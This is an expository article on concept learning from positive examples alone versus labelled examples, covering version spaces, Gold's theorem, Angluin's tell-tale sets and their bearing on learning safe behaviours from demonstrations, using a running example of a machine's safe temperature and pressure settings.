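# Learning from positive examples alone and from positive and negative examples

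## Positive examples, negative examples and what counts as learning

Concept learning is working out a general category from particular cases. For example, a child learns which strings of words are English sentences, a mail filter learns which messages are spam, and a robot learns which movements are safe. A positive example is an item that the learner knows belongs to the category, and a negative example is one it knows does not. Some learners get both kinds, but others get only positive examples, often because negative ones are ill-defined, or are expensive or dangerous to collect.

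Negative examples are often scarce in practice. Hospitals record confirmed cases of a disease but seldom certify that everyone else is healthy, and a click on a recommended film shows interest, but the absence of a click is ambiguous. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* and trace the concern to Leslie Valiant, who remarked in 1984 that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants. Large language models learn to write new, well-formed sentences from text that contains only positive examples of natural language, and *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites this success as a reason to revisit what a learner can acquire from positive examples alone.

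### Concepts, version spaces and closures

Learning theory treats a concept as the set of all items that belong to it. The target is the concept the learner is trying to learn. The hypothesis class is the set of concepts the learner considers possible, and theorists usually assume that the target is one of them.

In this example, a machine has temperature settings 1 to 20 and pressure settings 1 to 20. A setting of the whole machine is a pair (temperature, pressure), so there are 400 settings. The learner knows that the safe settings form a rectangle, meaning that a setting is safe if its temperature is between two limits and its pressure is between two other limits. There are 210 ways to choose a lower and an upper limit on a scale of 20, so the hypothesis class holds 210 × 210 = 44,100 rectangles. The learner does not know that the safe temperatures are 6 to 15 and the safe pressures 4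 to 11, which makes 80 safe settings.

The learner watches three safe runs, at (7,5), (9,8) and (14,10). These rule out any rectangle that omits one of them. The remaining rectangles form the version space, a term from Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which applied it to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy and discarded candidate rules as each new instance came in. The lower temperature limit can be any whole number from 1 to 7, and the upper one any from 14 to 20. The lower pressure limit can be any from 1 to 5, and the upper one any from 10 to 20. That leaves 7 × 7 × 5 × 11 = 2,695 rectangles.

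All of them disagree about something, but they agree on a core. Every one contains the temperatures 7 to 14 together with the pressures 5 to 10, a block of 48 settings. This core is the closure of the examples. In the notation of Ben-David and colleagues, if S is the set of positive examples and H the hypothesis class, then

- the version space is H_S = { h in H : S ⊆ h }, and
- the closure is the intersection of all h in H_S.

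The target is always in the version space, so the closure lies inside the target. After seeing three safe settings, the learner can be certain that 48 settings are safe. It cannot distinguish the other 32 safe settings from the 320 unsafe ones.

The size of the closure depends on the hypothesis class at least as much as on the examples. If the learner knew only that the safe settings fill some convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), it could be sure only of the 8 settings in the triangle formed by the same three runs. If any set of settings might be the safe one, it could be sure only of the settings used in those runs, because a learner needs assumptions about the class to infer anything beyond its examples.

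### What a positive example cannot refute

A positive example refutes the learner's current guess G if it lies in the target K but not in G. If G misses any part of K, some positive example would expose the error. If G contains all of K and more besides, no such example exists, because every item of K is already in G. A learner that settles on such a guess has overgeneralized, and positive examples will never correct it.

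Suppose the learner watches the machine until it has seen all 80 safe settings. The closure has then grown to the true rectangle, and further safe runs add no information. Yet 6 × 6 × 4 × 10 = 1,440 rectangles still fit the examples. All except the true one are too large, including the rectangle on which all 400 settings are safe.

Negative examples, by contrast, can refute a guess that includes something outside K but not one that is merely too small. With both kinds of example, every wrong guess can be refuted.

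Adding an unsafe run at (17,8) to the three safe runs rules out every rectangle that reaches temperature 17, because pressure 8 lies between pressures already known to be safe. The upper temperature limit must therefore be 14, 15 or 16, which reduces the version space from 2,695 rectangles to 7 × 3 × 5 × 11 = 1,155. Some unsafe runs rule out fewer rectangles. If the unsafe run were at (18,15) instead, it would show only that the upper temperature limit is below 18 or the upper pressure limit is below 15, without showing which. It would remove 630 rectangles and leave 2,065.

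*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a textbook account of version spaces, describes the same thing using two boundaries. The specific boundary consists of the smallest concepts that still fit the examples, the general boundary consists of the largest, and together they determine all the concepts in between. After the three safe runs, the specific boundary is the 48-setting block and the general boundary is all 400 of the machine's settings. Further safe runs can expand the specific boundary, but only an unsafe run can shrink the general one.

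The trouble arises only where one concept in the class contains another. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that an infinite class of languages is trivially learnable if no two of them share a sentence, since the first sentence gives the answer away. His example of the difficult case is a child who takes English to be a larger language that also allows sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Everything the child hears will be good English and will fit the larger language too. (Whether children really get no correction is a disputed matter among psychologists; the logic does not depend on it.)

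Rectangles are fairly easy to learn, because a handful of examples determines much about the rectangle. A second class, which will serve as the hard case, gives the learner almost nothing to generalize from. Either every setting is allowed, or every setting except one, and the learner does not know which one. The settings may be finite, like the machine's 400, or an endless sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on.

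With 400 settings there are 401 concepts in this class. Each safe run with a new setting rules out only the concept that forbids that setting, and the closure never includes a setting that hasn't been seen. After 399 different safe runs, two possibilities remain: the last setting is forbidden, or it is allowed and has not come up yet. If it is forbidden, more safe runs cannot show which possibility is true. A single negative example identifies the target immediately, even if it is the first example the learner sees.

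### Safe demonstrations as positive examples

In safety, the target is the set of safe behaviors. A safe demonstration is a positive example, and a demonstration labeled unsafe is a negative one. A learner that guesses too small a set is overcautious and avoids some safe behaviors, while one that guesses too large a set can do harm. Safe demonstrations can correct the first error but leave the second uncorrected.

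Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, make this exact for one case. Their items are policies, or complete ways of behaving, such as a style of driving. They summarize each policy by its expected features and assume that every safety constraint sets an upper limit on some weighted sum of those features. The set of safe policies is then convex, so any mixture of safe policies is safe, and the demonstrations guarantee the safety of everything in their convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains them all). The hull corresponds to the closure. The demonstrations cannot guarantee the safety of any policy outside it, because there are constraints under which all the demonstrations would be optimal and that policy unsafe. They therefore call the hull "the largest set we can choose while ensuring safety". For example,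 demonstrations of left and right turns by drivers with different goals can help a car drive straight on safely.

How much an example shows depends on what is being labelled. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), a robot moves through a space divided into cells, some of them forbidden, and each example is a whole trajectory. A safe trajectory shows that every cell it visits is allowed, but an unsafe one shows only that at least one of its cells is forbidden, much as the unsafe run at (18,15) left open which limit it had broken. So a negative example can show that there is a forbidden cell, which no positive example can, without showing which cell it is. A long trajectory that ends in an accident may leave many possibilities.

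A demonstration also has to be a positive example of the right set. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) define the safe language as the language a model should speak, minus any strings that also belong to a harmful language. A harmful string is a negative example of the safe language, but a string from the language the model should speak is not necessarily a positive example, because it may later appear on the list of harmful strings. A factory log has the same weakness if it records which runs finished the job but not which were safe.

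### What counts as success

Whether positive examples are enough depends on how the examples are presented and what the learner must achieve. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) defines two ways of presenting examples. A text is an infinite sequence that includes every positive example at least once, in any order, and no negative ones. An informant presents every item, correctly labelled as positive or negative. A text for the machine must eventually include the safe setting (15,11), but it may first repeat the other 79 safe settings for a million steps, so the learner can't conclude anything from a setting not having appeared yet.

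A list of known harms gives the learner less information than an informant, which labels every string. In the setting of Anastasopoulos and colleagues, some strings lie in neither language and are never labeled. The learner therefore gets some negative examples, perhaps infinitely many, but not all of them.

Gold's standard of success was identification in the limit. At every step the learner sees one more example and names a concept. It succeeds if after some finite time it names the target and never changes its guess. It need not know when it has reached that point, and nobody tells it whether a guess was right. The standard applies to a whole class of concepts, so one learner must succeed on every target in the class and every permissible sequence of examples. As Johnson observes, asking whether a single language is learnable makes no sense, since a learner that always names that language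 would pass.

A learner can identify a language even if the examples would never refute some wrong guesses. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) overstates the difficulty in claiming that a learner without negative examples cannot distinguish two languages if one is a subset of the other. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, give a simple counterexample with two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. The learner guesses the even-length language unless an odd-length string appears, and then switches permanently. It ends up right in both cases, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that its current guess is correct, because the first odd-length string may arrive after any number of even-length ones. Gold's main result was that many classes of languages cannot be identified from text even without such a guarantee.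 These include even the class of regular languages, the simple ones that a finite automaton can recognize.

Approximate learning, or PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, does limit the number of random examples the learner gets, but it tolerates some error. With high probability, the learner must produce a guess that is wrong on only a small share of the items it will meet. In the positive-only version that Ben-David and colleagues study, the examples come only from the target, but the error counts both items wrongly included and items wrongly left out. If all 400 settings are equally common, a learner that calls only the 48-setting block safe errs on 32 settings, or 8 percent. One that calls everything safe errs on 320, or 80 percent, even though both guesses fit the three safe runs.

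The share of errors also depends on which settings operators will use. In the class with one forbidden setting, the guess "everything is allowed" is wrong on at most one setting in 400. But if operators choose the forbidden setting half the time, the guess is wrong half the time. A sample made up only of safe runs can look identical whether operators choose that setting rarely or often.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced generation in the limit, a standard that does not require the learner to describe the target. After finitely many errors, the learner must output only items that belong to the target and that it has not yet seen. The target has to be infinite, since a learner on the 80-setting rectangle would eventually run out of new safe settings to propose. In the terms of *Why Code, Why Now*, the learner only has to stay within some infinite part of the target, so it does not need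 to find the target's boundary.

Learning theorists have responded in several ways to the problem of a learner guessing too large a concept. Some results show that negative examples are necessary, and others show that positive examples are enough if the class of concepts is sufficiently restricted. Other results use what a random sample leaves out as information. Some theorists require the learner only to produce good examples, while others still require it to learn the concept and show how few negative examples suffice when a teacher chooses them or the learner can ask questions.

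## Gold's theorem and the view that positive examples cannot settle the boundary

The view that a learner needs negative examples rests largely on one theorem in Gold's 1967 paper. The proof is short and accepted. Because the theorem depends on several assumptions about the learner's task, researchers have disagreed for decades about what it implies for children, and similar questions arise for a robot that learns from safe runs.

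### Gold's model

The proofs use a more exact definition of identification in the limit. A language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and a learner is a function f from finite lists of examples to names of languages. The learner identifies a target language L from a text s1, s2, s3, ... if there is a step N such that f(s1, ..., sn) is the same name for L for every n > N. The learner identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class from every text for that language.

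Shafer's course notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), which share their title with Gold's paper, present the model as a game about sets of whole numbers. The teacher reveals that 6 is in the set, and the learner guesses {6}. When the teacher reveals 18, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, and keeps that guess after 60. The teacher then reveals 14, which is not a multiple of 6, so the learner guesses the even numbers, and keeps that guess after 1002. This guess is correct if the target is the set of even numbers, but if the target is every even number except 50, the guess is wrong and no number the teacher can reveal will contradict it.

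Gold also required the learner to be a computer program, and he allowed two kinds of name for a language. A tester is a program that decides whether any given string belongs to the language, and a generator is a program that lists its strings. The two main proofs below work for any function f, computable or not, but these details matter for some of Gold's other results.

### Why every learner fails on some text

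Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify from text a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

To see why, suppose a machine has settings 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The safe settings may be any finite set or all of the settings. Let f be any learner, and let an adversary choose its examples.

1. The adversary shows setting 1 over and over. This is a legitimate text for the concept {1}, so f must name {1} at some point. If it never does, it has failed on {1} and the proof is finished.
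2. Once f names {1}, the adversary shows setting 2 and keeps repeating it. The whole sequence is now a legitimate text for {1, 2}, so f must at some point name {1, 2} or fail on that concept.
3. Once f names {1, 2}, the adversary moves on to setting 3, and so on without end.

If f gets stuck at some stage n, it has failed on the finite set {1, ..., n}. If it never gets stuck, every setting eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for the set of all settings. But f has named {1}, then {1, 2}, then {1, 2, 3}, and so on, changing its guess infinitely often, so it fails on the infinite set. The same argument works for the strings of any infinite language. As Johnson points out, the proof only requires that a sequence exists on which f fails, so the adversary needn't be a real opponent who can read the learner's guesses.

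The class of all finite languages can be identified from positive examples. A learner that guesses the set of strings it has seen will be right once every string in the language has appeared. Adding a single infinite language makes the class impossible to identify. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, note that this rules out the class of all regular languages and the class of all context-free languages, since each contains every finite language and some infinite ones.

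The adversary used only the sets {1, ..., n} and the set of all settings, though people often describe the theorem as a result about enormous classes. Even if we tell the learner that the safe settings run from 1 up to some limit, or have no limit, it cannot identify the target from safe runs in every case. Johnson states more generally that a class is unidentifiable from text if it contains an infinite chain of ever larger languages and their union.

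The hard case from the previous section, in which either every setting is allowed or all but one are, contains no such chain, but a similar adversary still defeats every learner. Shafer leaves this result to students as an exercise. The adversary holds back setting 1 and cycles through the others until the learner guesses "all except 1". It then shows setting 1, holds back the smallest setting that has not yet appeared, and waits for the learner to name it as forbidden. If the learner always does so, every setting eventually appears, and the learner has changed its guess infinitely often although everything is allowed. If the learner knew that exactly one setting was forbidden, it could succeed by always naming the smallest setting it had not yet seen as the forbidden one.

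Shafer also gives a second proof of Gold's theorem, based on an idea that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. This proof shows more clearly what kind of error is unavoidable. If a learner can identify the set of all settings, some finite list of examples must lock it onto the guess that every setting is safe, so that no further example changes that guess. Otherwise an adversary could always find more examples that changed it, and could build a text that includes every setting but on which the learner never settles. Suppose the list contains only settings 1, 4 and 9, and these are the only safe ones. If the adversary shows the list and then repeats setting 1 forever, the learner will continue to guess that every setting is safe. Any learner that can identify the infinite set will therefore overgeneralize permanently on some finite one.

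### Why an informant removes the difficulty

When an informant labels every item, a simple method that Gold called identification by enumeration works for every countable class, meaning every class whose concepts can be listed as L1, L2, L3, and so on. The learner always guesses the first concept on the list that agrees with all the labels so far.

Suppose the target first appears at position k. Each of the k − 1 concepts before it differs from the target on at least one item, which the concept either wrongly omits or wrongly includes. The informant eventually labels that item, and the label rules the concept out. After finitely many labels, all k − 1 are ruled out, and the learner guesses Lk, which no later label contradicts. The learner changes its guess at most k − 1 times.

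The same method can fail on a text, because no positive example rules out an earlier concept that contains the target. If the list starts with "all settings allowed", the learner never rejects it. Reordering the list helps when the class is finite, since smaller concepts can then come before the larger ones that contain them. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* describes how Dana Angluin used this ordering to show that every finite class is identifiable from text. The ordering is impossible in the infinite version of the hard case, because the full set would have to come after infinitely many smaller ones, and each item in a list has only finitely many items before it.

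Gold's theorem therefore doesn't apply to the machine with 400 settings. Even if any subset of the 400 could be the safe set, a learner that labels every setting it has seen as safe and all others as unsafe will be right once every safe setting has appeared. This counts as success by Gold's standard, even though the learner has only memorized the safe settings.

The informant result is more limited when the learner must be a program. According to Johnson, Gold showed that such a learner can identify the primitive recursive languages, a broad class that includes all regular and context-free languages, but not the class of all recursive languages (those for which some program decides membership). To learn by enumeration, the program must check which concepts on its list fit the labels. No program can list a tester for every recursive language without also listing some programs that run forever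 on certain strings.

An informant is also hard to provide. For the machine, someone would have to try every unsafe setting or recognize it as unsafe in advance. In the hard case, one negative example is enough, but it may not appear for a million steps, and the learner may classify the forbidden setting as safe until then.

### From the theorem to innate knowledge

The best-known argument built on the theorem concerns how children learn to speak. Johnson reconstructs it as follows. If nothing limits the languages a child might consider, those languages will include an infinite chain of the kind that defeats every learner who gets no negative examples. Children do not get negative examples, yet they learn their language, so something must limit what they consider from the start. Children are unlikely to have learned these limits, because they need them so early and the limits appear to be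 so intricate, so the limits must be innate.

Shafer lists children's errors such as "I goed to the store", "Auntie is a good cooker" and "Don't giggle me". Children rarely hear adults say these things, so they probably arrive at them by extending a rule too far. They seem to get little direct correction and tend to ignore what they do get, yet they eventually stop making these errors. Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) describe another part of the case that learning alone cannot explain language, though they dispute that conclusion. According to this argument, what children hear is inconsistent and incomplete, so they are bound to make wrong guesses and must somehow recover from them.

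Parents seldom tell a child that a sentence is ungrammatical, but several researchers have argued that they give "noisy feedback", responding in certain ways more often after bad sentences than after good ones. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, calculated that this signal is too weak to be of much use, because a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. For example, if a parent asked "What?" after 20 percent of bad sentences and 10 percent of good ones, a single "What?" would only double the odds that the sentence was bad. Marcus also found that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages, although all normal children learn to speak.

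Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, looked at a more informative kind of response. Parents often check what a child means by restating it in the conventional form. Chouinard and Clark argue that because the meaning is the same but the wording is different, the child infers that the adult is offering a correction, and the difference shows where the error is. They studied recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French.

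Evidence from five children cannot show that every child gets such help, so it does not answer Marcus's point about universality. His figure of 85 repetitions is a weaker objection to this evidence, because he calculated it for a signal that only becomes more or less frequent, whereas a child who understands a reformulation as a correction could learn from a single one. Reformulations would also come where they are most useful, because a child whose grammar is too permissive will sometimes say the sentences it wrongly permits, and those are the ones a parent needs to correct. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* calls the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone "now-contentious", which seems fair.

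### Where the argument about children breaks down

Johnson thinks both supporters and critics of the argument have misread the theorem, so his objection does not depend on how that dispute turns out.

Gold's proof depends on how the languages in the class are related to one another, not on how complicated any individual language is. The proof works even with sets as simple as {1, ..., n}, so the critics who blamed the complexity of human grammar were mistaken. It also holds if each "string" includes a description of the situation, the speaker's tone and the meaning of the sentence, which answers the complaint that Gold's learner receives bare strings without context or meaning.

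Johnson argues that Gold's theorem covers every learner, including one who notices what they do not hear. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had suggested that children learn this way, by predicting what adults will say and treating a failed prediction as a sign that the rule behind it was wrong. Suppose a learner drops a larger language for a smaller one whenever 1,000 examples pass without a sentence that only the larger one allows. The adversary can hold back such sentences for 1,000 examples, wait for the learner to switch, release one, and begin again with a still larger language.

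Johnson thinks the argument's real weakness is that it uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, some learner must succeed on every possible text, but may take any finite amount of time. In the ordinary sense, nearly all normal children acquire something close enough to their language within a few years, from the speech they normally hear. Neither sense implies the other. We know human languages are learnable in the ordinary sense, but the theorem concerns Gold's. Nobody has shown that children could learn from every sequence of sentences an adversary might devise.

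Johnson brings out the difference by adding a deadline. He cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after hearing about 4,280,000 sentences. Suppose two languages have some sentences in common, and an adversary presents only shared sentences until the deadline, repeating them if necessary. Whichever language the learner names, the adversary can continue with sentences from the other. So no learner with a deadline can be sure of telling even two overlapping languages apart if an adversary chooses the order of the sentences. Since children do learn in a limited time, either the speech they hear must be far from the worst case or they must not identify the language exactly. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's result that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which causes no trouble for people who use calculators.

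This means the argument does not prove that grammar is innate. Children may still have innate limits of some kind, but Gold's theorem does not help determine whether they do.

### What the theorem implies for safe demonstrations

Suppose a robot learns from safe demonstrations under all of Gold's assumptions. As far as its designers know, any finite set of behaviors could be the true safe set, and so could at least one infinite set. The demonstrations eventually include every safe behavior but may come in any order, and the robot must settle on exactly the right set. Then for every learning method, there is a possible safe set and a complete sequence of demonstrations of that set from which the method never settles on it.

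A robot can still avoid every unsafe behavior by treating only the behaviors it has seen as safe. If the safe set is infinite, this robot fails Gold's test because it always has more to add. But the Blums' argument shows that any method that can settle on the infinite set will, for some finite safe set, wrongly settle on the infinite one and stay there. Safe demonstrations will never expose the mistake. The operators also can't wait until learning is complete and then stop supervising, because there is in general no way to decide whether a learner has reached its final guess, as Lange and colleagues note.

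Gold's negative result depends largely on letting an adversary choose the order of the examples. Gold found an exception when he restricted that choice. If a primitive recursive function (one of a large family of rules that always give an answer) produces the text, and the learner may answer with a generator, the learner can identify every language whose strings a program can list. It guesses the first rule on its list that reproduces the examples so far in the right order, and any wrong rule eventually produces an item that doesn't match the text. Human demonstrators are unlikely to follow such a rule, and Johnson sees no interesting psychological application. A more natural restriction is to draw the examples at random, as Horning did, and Angluin after him in 1988. The continued absence of a behavior then counts as evidence that the behavior is not allowed, which it cannot do in Gold's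 model.

Exact identification is another demanding requirement, because the learner fails if its guess is wrong about a single item, however rarely that item comes up. Approximate learning allows such errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's standard of generation does not require identification at all, though examples can still arrive in any order and the class can be any countable collection of infinite languages.

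Gold sets no time limit, which, by contrast, favors the learner. His negative result is stronger for it, since even unlimited time does not help. But his positive results, including the one for informants, are weaker, because they guarantee only that the learner's guess will be right eventually. That is little help to an operator who has to approve a robot next month. Approximate learning also does without the assumption of unlimited time.

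The class of possible safe sets must also let the adversary keep enlarging the target or releasing items it has held back. Restricting the class can prevent this, and in 1980 Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable from text. For a robot, the restriction has to come from what its designers know about the task. For example, if they are sure that speed has some upper limit, the possible safe sets are {1, ..., n} for some n, and the learner can guess that the limit is the highest speed it has seen. If speed may have no limit, every learner fails on some text, and no number of safe runs can make up for not knowing that a limit exists.

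Those who rely on a few chosen negative examples, or on questions the learner can ask, may accept all four assumptions but reject the premise that the learner must work from a text alone.

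## Tell-tale sets and the view that a restricted class is enough

Gold's theorem shows that there are classes no learner can identify from positive examples alone, but it leaves open which classes a learner can identify. In 1980, Dana Angluin kept Gold's standard of success and his adversary, and found the exact property that makes a class identifiable from text. Her result supports the view that a learner can do without negative examples if its designers know enough to narrow the possible targets.

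### Angluin's condition

A tell-tale set for a concept L is a finite subset T of L such that no concept in the class contains T and is also a proper subset of L.

The definition excludes only concepts that contain T and are properly contained in L, because if the target is one of these and the learner guesses L, positive examples never correct the error. Larger concepts may contain T, and so may concepts that only partly overlap L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without this risk, because any other concept that contains T has some item outside L. If the target is one of those concepts, the learner will eventually see a positive example that is not in L.

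By Angluin's theorem, a class is identifiable from text exactly when every concept in it has a tell-tale set. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state the theorem in this form for countable classes and ideal learners, which may be any function, computable or not. If the learner must be a computer program, a program must also be able to list the tell-tales.

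### Why tell-tales are enough

The learner has a list of the concepts L1, L2, L3, ... with tell-tales T1, T2, T3, ... It always guesses the first concept on the list that contains every example so far and whose whole tell-tale has appeared among those examples.

Suppose the target first appears at position k, as Lk. Lk contains every example, and all of Tk has appeared after finitely many steps, so Lk passes both tests from then on. The learner can then be wrong only if it chooses an earlier concept Li, and there are two cases.

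- If Li lacks some item of the target, that item eventually appears in the text and rules Li out.
- If Li contains the target and more besides, Ti cannot lie entirely inside the target, because the target would then be a smaller concept containing Ti. Some item of Ti therefore never appears, and Li never passes the second test.

Only k − 1 concepts come before Lk, so after finitely many steps the learner guesses Lk and stays there. The second test prevents the learner from getting stuck on a concept that is too large, as Gold's method of enumeration could on texts.

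### Why tell-tales are necessary

The proof of the converse uses locking sequences, the Blums' idea from the previous section. A locking sequence for L is a finite sequence of items from L after which the learner names L and keeps naming it, whatever further items from L it sees. The Blums' argument works for any concept, so every learner that identifies L has a locking sequence for L.

Let T be the set of items in the locking sequence, and suppose the class had a concept L′ that contained T and was a proper subset of L. The adversary could show the locking sequence and then all of L′. This is a text for L′, but every item in it also belongs to L, so the learner would keep naming L and fail to identify L′. Since the learner identifies every concept in the class, no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale for L.

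### What a program needs

*Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out, citing Angluin's paper, that the existence of tell-tales is not enough for a learning program. The program also needs access to them, but Lange and colleagues explain that a procedure that lists the items of each tell-tale is enough, even if it never indicates that a list is complete. The learner applies the second test to the items listed so far. It may guess too large a concept for a while, but it drops that guess when the procedure lists an item that the text never shows.

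A locking sequence shows why no stronger condition is necessary. Given a learning program that identifies the class, a second program can search for a locking sequence for L by trying one finite sequence after another. It lists each candidate's items and abandons the candidate if it finds further items from L that change the learner's guess. After finitely many failures, it reaches a candidate for which no further items from L change the guess. The items listed from failed candidates can stay, since adding items of L to a tell-tale leaves it a tell-tale. The search never confirms that it has found a locking sequence, because the next continuation it tries might still change the guess.

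If tell-tales exist but no program can list them, a weaker kind of learning is still possible. After some point every guess describes the target correctly, but the learner may keep switching between different descriptions of it.

### The two examples

In the rectangle class, two opposite corners are a tell-tale. The machine's safe settings have temperatures from 6 to 15 and pressures from 4 to 11, so the corners are (6,4) and (15,11). Any rectangle that contains both corners contains all 80 safe settings. After seeing safe runs at these two corners, the learner has 1,440 rectangles left in the version space, the same number as after seeing all 80.

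The learner cannot tell that the corners it has seen are the target's corners. Any of the other 1,439 rectangles could still be the target, with at least one corner yet to appear. The learner succeeds because it never guesses a rectangle before seeing that rectangle's corners. This is a case of the subset principle, the rule of never guessing a concept when a smaller one also fits the examples.

Corners also work on unbounded scales, as long as every rectangle has finite limits. If the class also included a region with no upper temperature limit, that region would have no tell-tale, because any finite set of its settings also fits inside a rectangle with a high enough limit.

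The class with at most one forbidden setting has the same problem when there are infinitely many settings, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The concept "everything is allowed" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of settings the learner has seen leaves out some setting n, and the smaller concept "all except n" also fits. So no finite number of safe examples can justify the guess that everything is allowed.

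If a learner identifies "everything is allowed", it has a locking sequence for that concept. Suppose the sequence contains 1,000 different settings. For every setting n outside those 1,000, some text for "all except n" begins with the same sequence, and on that text the learner keeps guessing "everything is allowed". It therefore fails on all but at most 1,000 of the infinitely many "all except n" concepts.

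Removing the concept "everything is allowed" makes the class identifiable. No concept of the form "all except n" contains another, so any single allowed setting is a tell-tale. The learner from the previous section, which guesses that the smallest unseen setting is the forbidden one, now succeeds. If setting 50 is forbidden, its guess is correct and stays correct once settings 1 to 49 have appeared.

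The learner is right, but it can never be certain that a setting it hasn't seen is positive. With rectangles it can be, because the corners form what Angluin called a characteristic set, a finite set of examples that, if positive, guarantee that the whole concept is positive. Lange and colleagues use a version of the one-missing-item class to show that a class can be identifiable without characteristic sets.

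Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, let the learner submit several guesses at each step and require only that, from some point on, one of them is always correct. If the class includes "everything is allowed", one guess is not enough but two are: "everything is allowed" and "all except the smallest unseen setting". In general, k guesses suffice exactly when the class splits into k classes that are each identifiable with a single guess. If up to two settings may be forbidden, the learner needs three guesses, one each for zero, one and two forbidden settings.

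Two identifiable classes can have an unidentifiable union, even when one contains a single concept. This complicates any attempt to restrict the class a little at a time. Charikar and colleagues contrast this result with approximate learning from labeled examples, where the union of a fixed number of learnable classes is always learnable.

### Finite thickness and pattern languages

Checking every concept for a tell-tale can be hard, so Angluin also gave a simpler test. A class has finite thickness if each item belongs to only finitely many of its concepts. Every concept in such a class has a tell-tale. To build one for a concept L, take any item x in L. Only finitely many concepts in the class contain x and are proper subsets of L. For each of these, pick an item in L that the subset lacks. Those items, together with x, form a tell-tale.

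Angluin's example was the pattern languages. A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables, such as 0x or xx, and its language is the set of strings made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same string wherever that variable occurs. With the symbols 0 and 1, the pattern xx gives 00, 11, 0101, 1010 and so on. Replacement never makes a pattern shorter, so a string of five symbols can come only from patterns of at most five symbols. There are finitely many of these, apart from the names of the variables, so the class has finite thickness.

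The pattern 0x generates every string of two or more symbols that starts with 0. The strings 00 and 01 are a tell-tale for this language because the only other patterns that generate both are xy and x, whose languages are larger.

The guarantee no longer holds if a variable may also stand for the empty string, because 0, 0x, 0xx, 0xxx and infinitely many other patterns then all produce the string 0. Lange and colleagues recount that whether this wider class was still learnable remained open for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not for alphabets of several sizes. Angluin had found something similar for a restricted family of regular expressions, which is identifiable if every repeated part must occur at least once, but not if it may be absent, provided the alphabet has at least two symbols.

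Finite thickness is sufficient for identification but not necessary. The class of all finite languages lacks it and is still identifiable. The same is true of the class of finite rectangles on endless scales, where the setting (7,5) belongs to infinitely many rectangles.

If a class has finite thickness, a learner can also identify every union of up to k of its concepts, for any fixed k. A designer who knows that the safe behaviors fall into at most three groups, each of a kind with finite thickness, still has a guarantee. The designer must know the bound, because the guarantee can fail when the number of concepts in a union is finite but unbounded. Lange and colleagues consider the class that contains every single-string language and the language of all strings. Each string belongs to only two of these languages, so the class has finite thickness. But its finite unions include every finite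 language and an infinite one, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify all of them from positive examples alone.

### Wrong examples

All of this assumes that every example in the text is positive. Li and colleagues show how much can depend on that assumption. The class in which exactly one setting is forbidden is identifiable from a clean text, but not from a text that may contain one wrong example. The adversary can list 1, 2, 3 and so on, leaving nothing out. This sequence is a text for "all except 7" with one wrong example, 7, and equally a text for "all except 8" with one wrong example, 8. The learner sees the same sequence whatever the target is, so it cannot tell which setting is forbidden.

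This class is an extreme case because all the evidence is in a single item. Rectangles as large as the machine's safe region are less vulnerable to a false example, but the learner has to change its method. If someone records an unsafe run at (20,20) as safe, a learner that trusts its examples will expand its guess to temperatures 6 to 20 and pressures 4 to 20. That rectangle contains 255 settings, 175 of them unsafe, and no later safe run will correct it. A learner that knew that one example might be false could wait until the examples filled some rectangle completely, with at most one example left over. Once all 80 safe settings had appeared, only the true rectangle would meet this condition.

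Li and colleagues also study learning from unlabeled pairs of items in which exactly one item is positive. For example, an operator might remember that one of two runs was unsafe but not which one. The learner sees an infinite sequence of such pairs, and every positive item must appear in at least one of them.

For the class with exactly one forbidden setting s, the learner can identify s from these pairs despite any finite number of errors. Since s is the only negative item, every correct pair contains it. The learner counts, for each setting it has seen, how many pairs lack that setting, and names the setting with the lowest count as forbidden. In the worked example, the settings are numbered from 0, setting 3 is forbidden, and the pairs are {3,0}, {3,1}, {0,4}, {3,2}, {3,4} and {3,5}. The pair {0,4} is wrong because both settings are allowed. Setting 3 is absent from one pair, settings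 0 and 4 from four each, and settings 1, 2 and 5 from five each, so the learner names 3.

This works for any finite number of wrong pairs, and the learner need not know the number. The count for s never exceeds the number of wrong pairs. The count for any other setting t grows without limit, because the sequence must keep showing new allowed settings, and all but finitely many of them appear in correct pairs with s, which leave out t. Any setting that first appears late already has a high count, so only finitely many others ever have a count as low as that of s.

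A wrong example in a text looks the same as a correct one, but a wrong pair can be recognized because it lacks the item that all the correct pairs share. This advantage comes from negative evidence, since every correct pair contains a forbidden setting, although nobody has marked which one it is. No correct pair could exist if everything were allowed.

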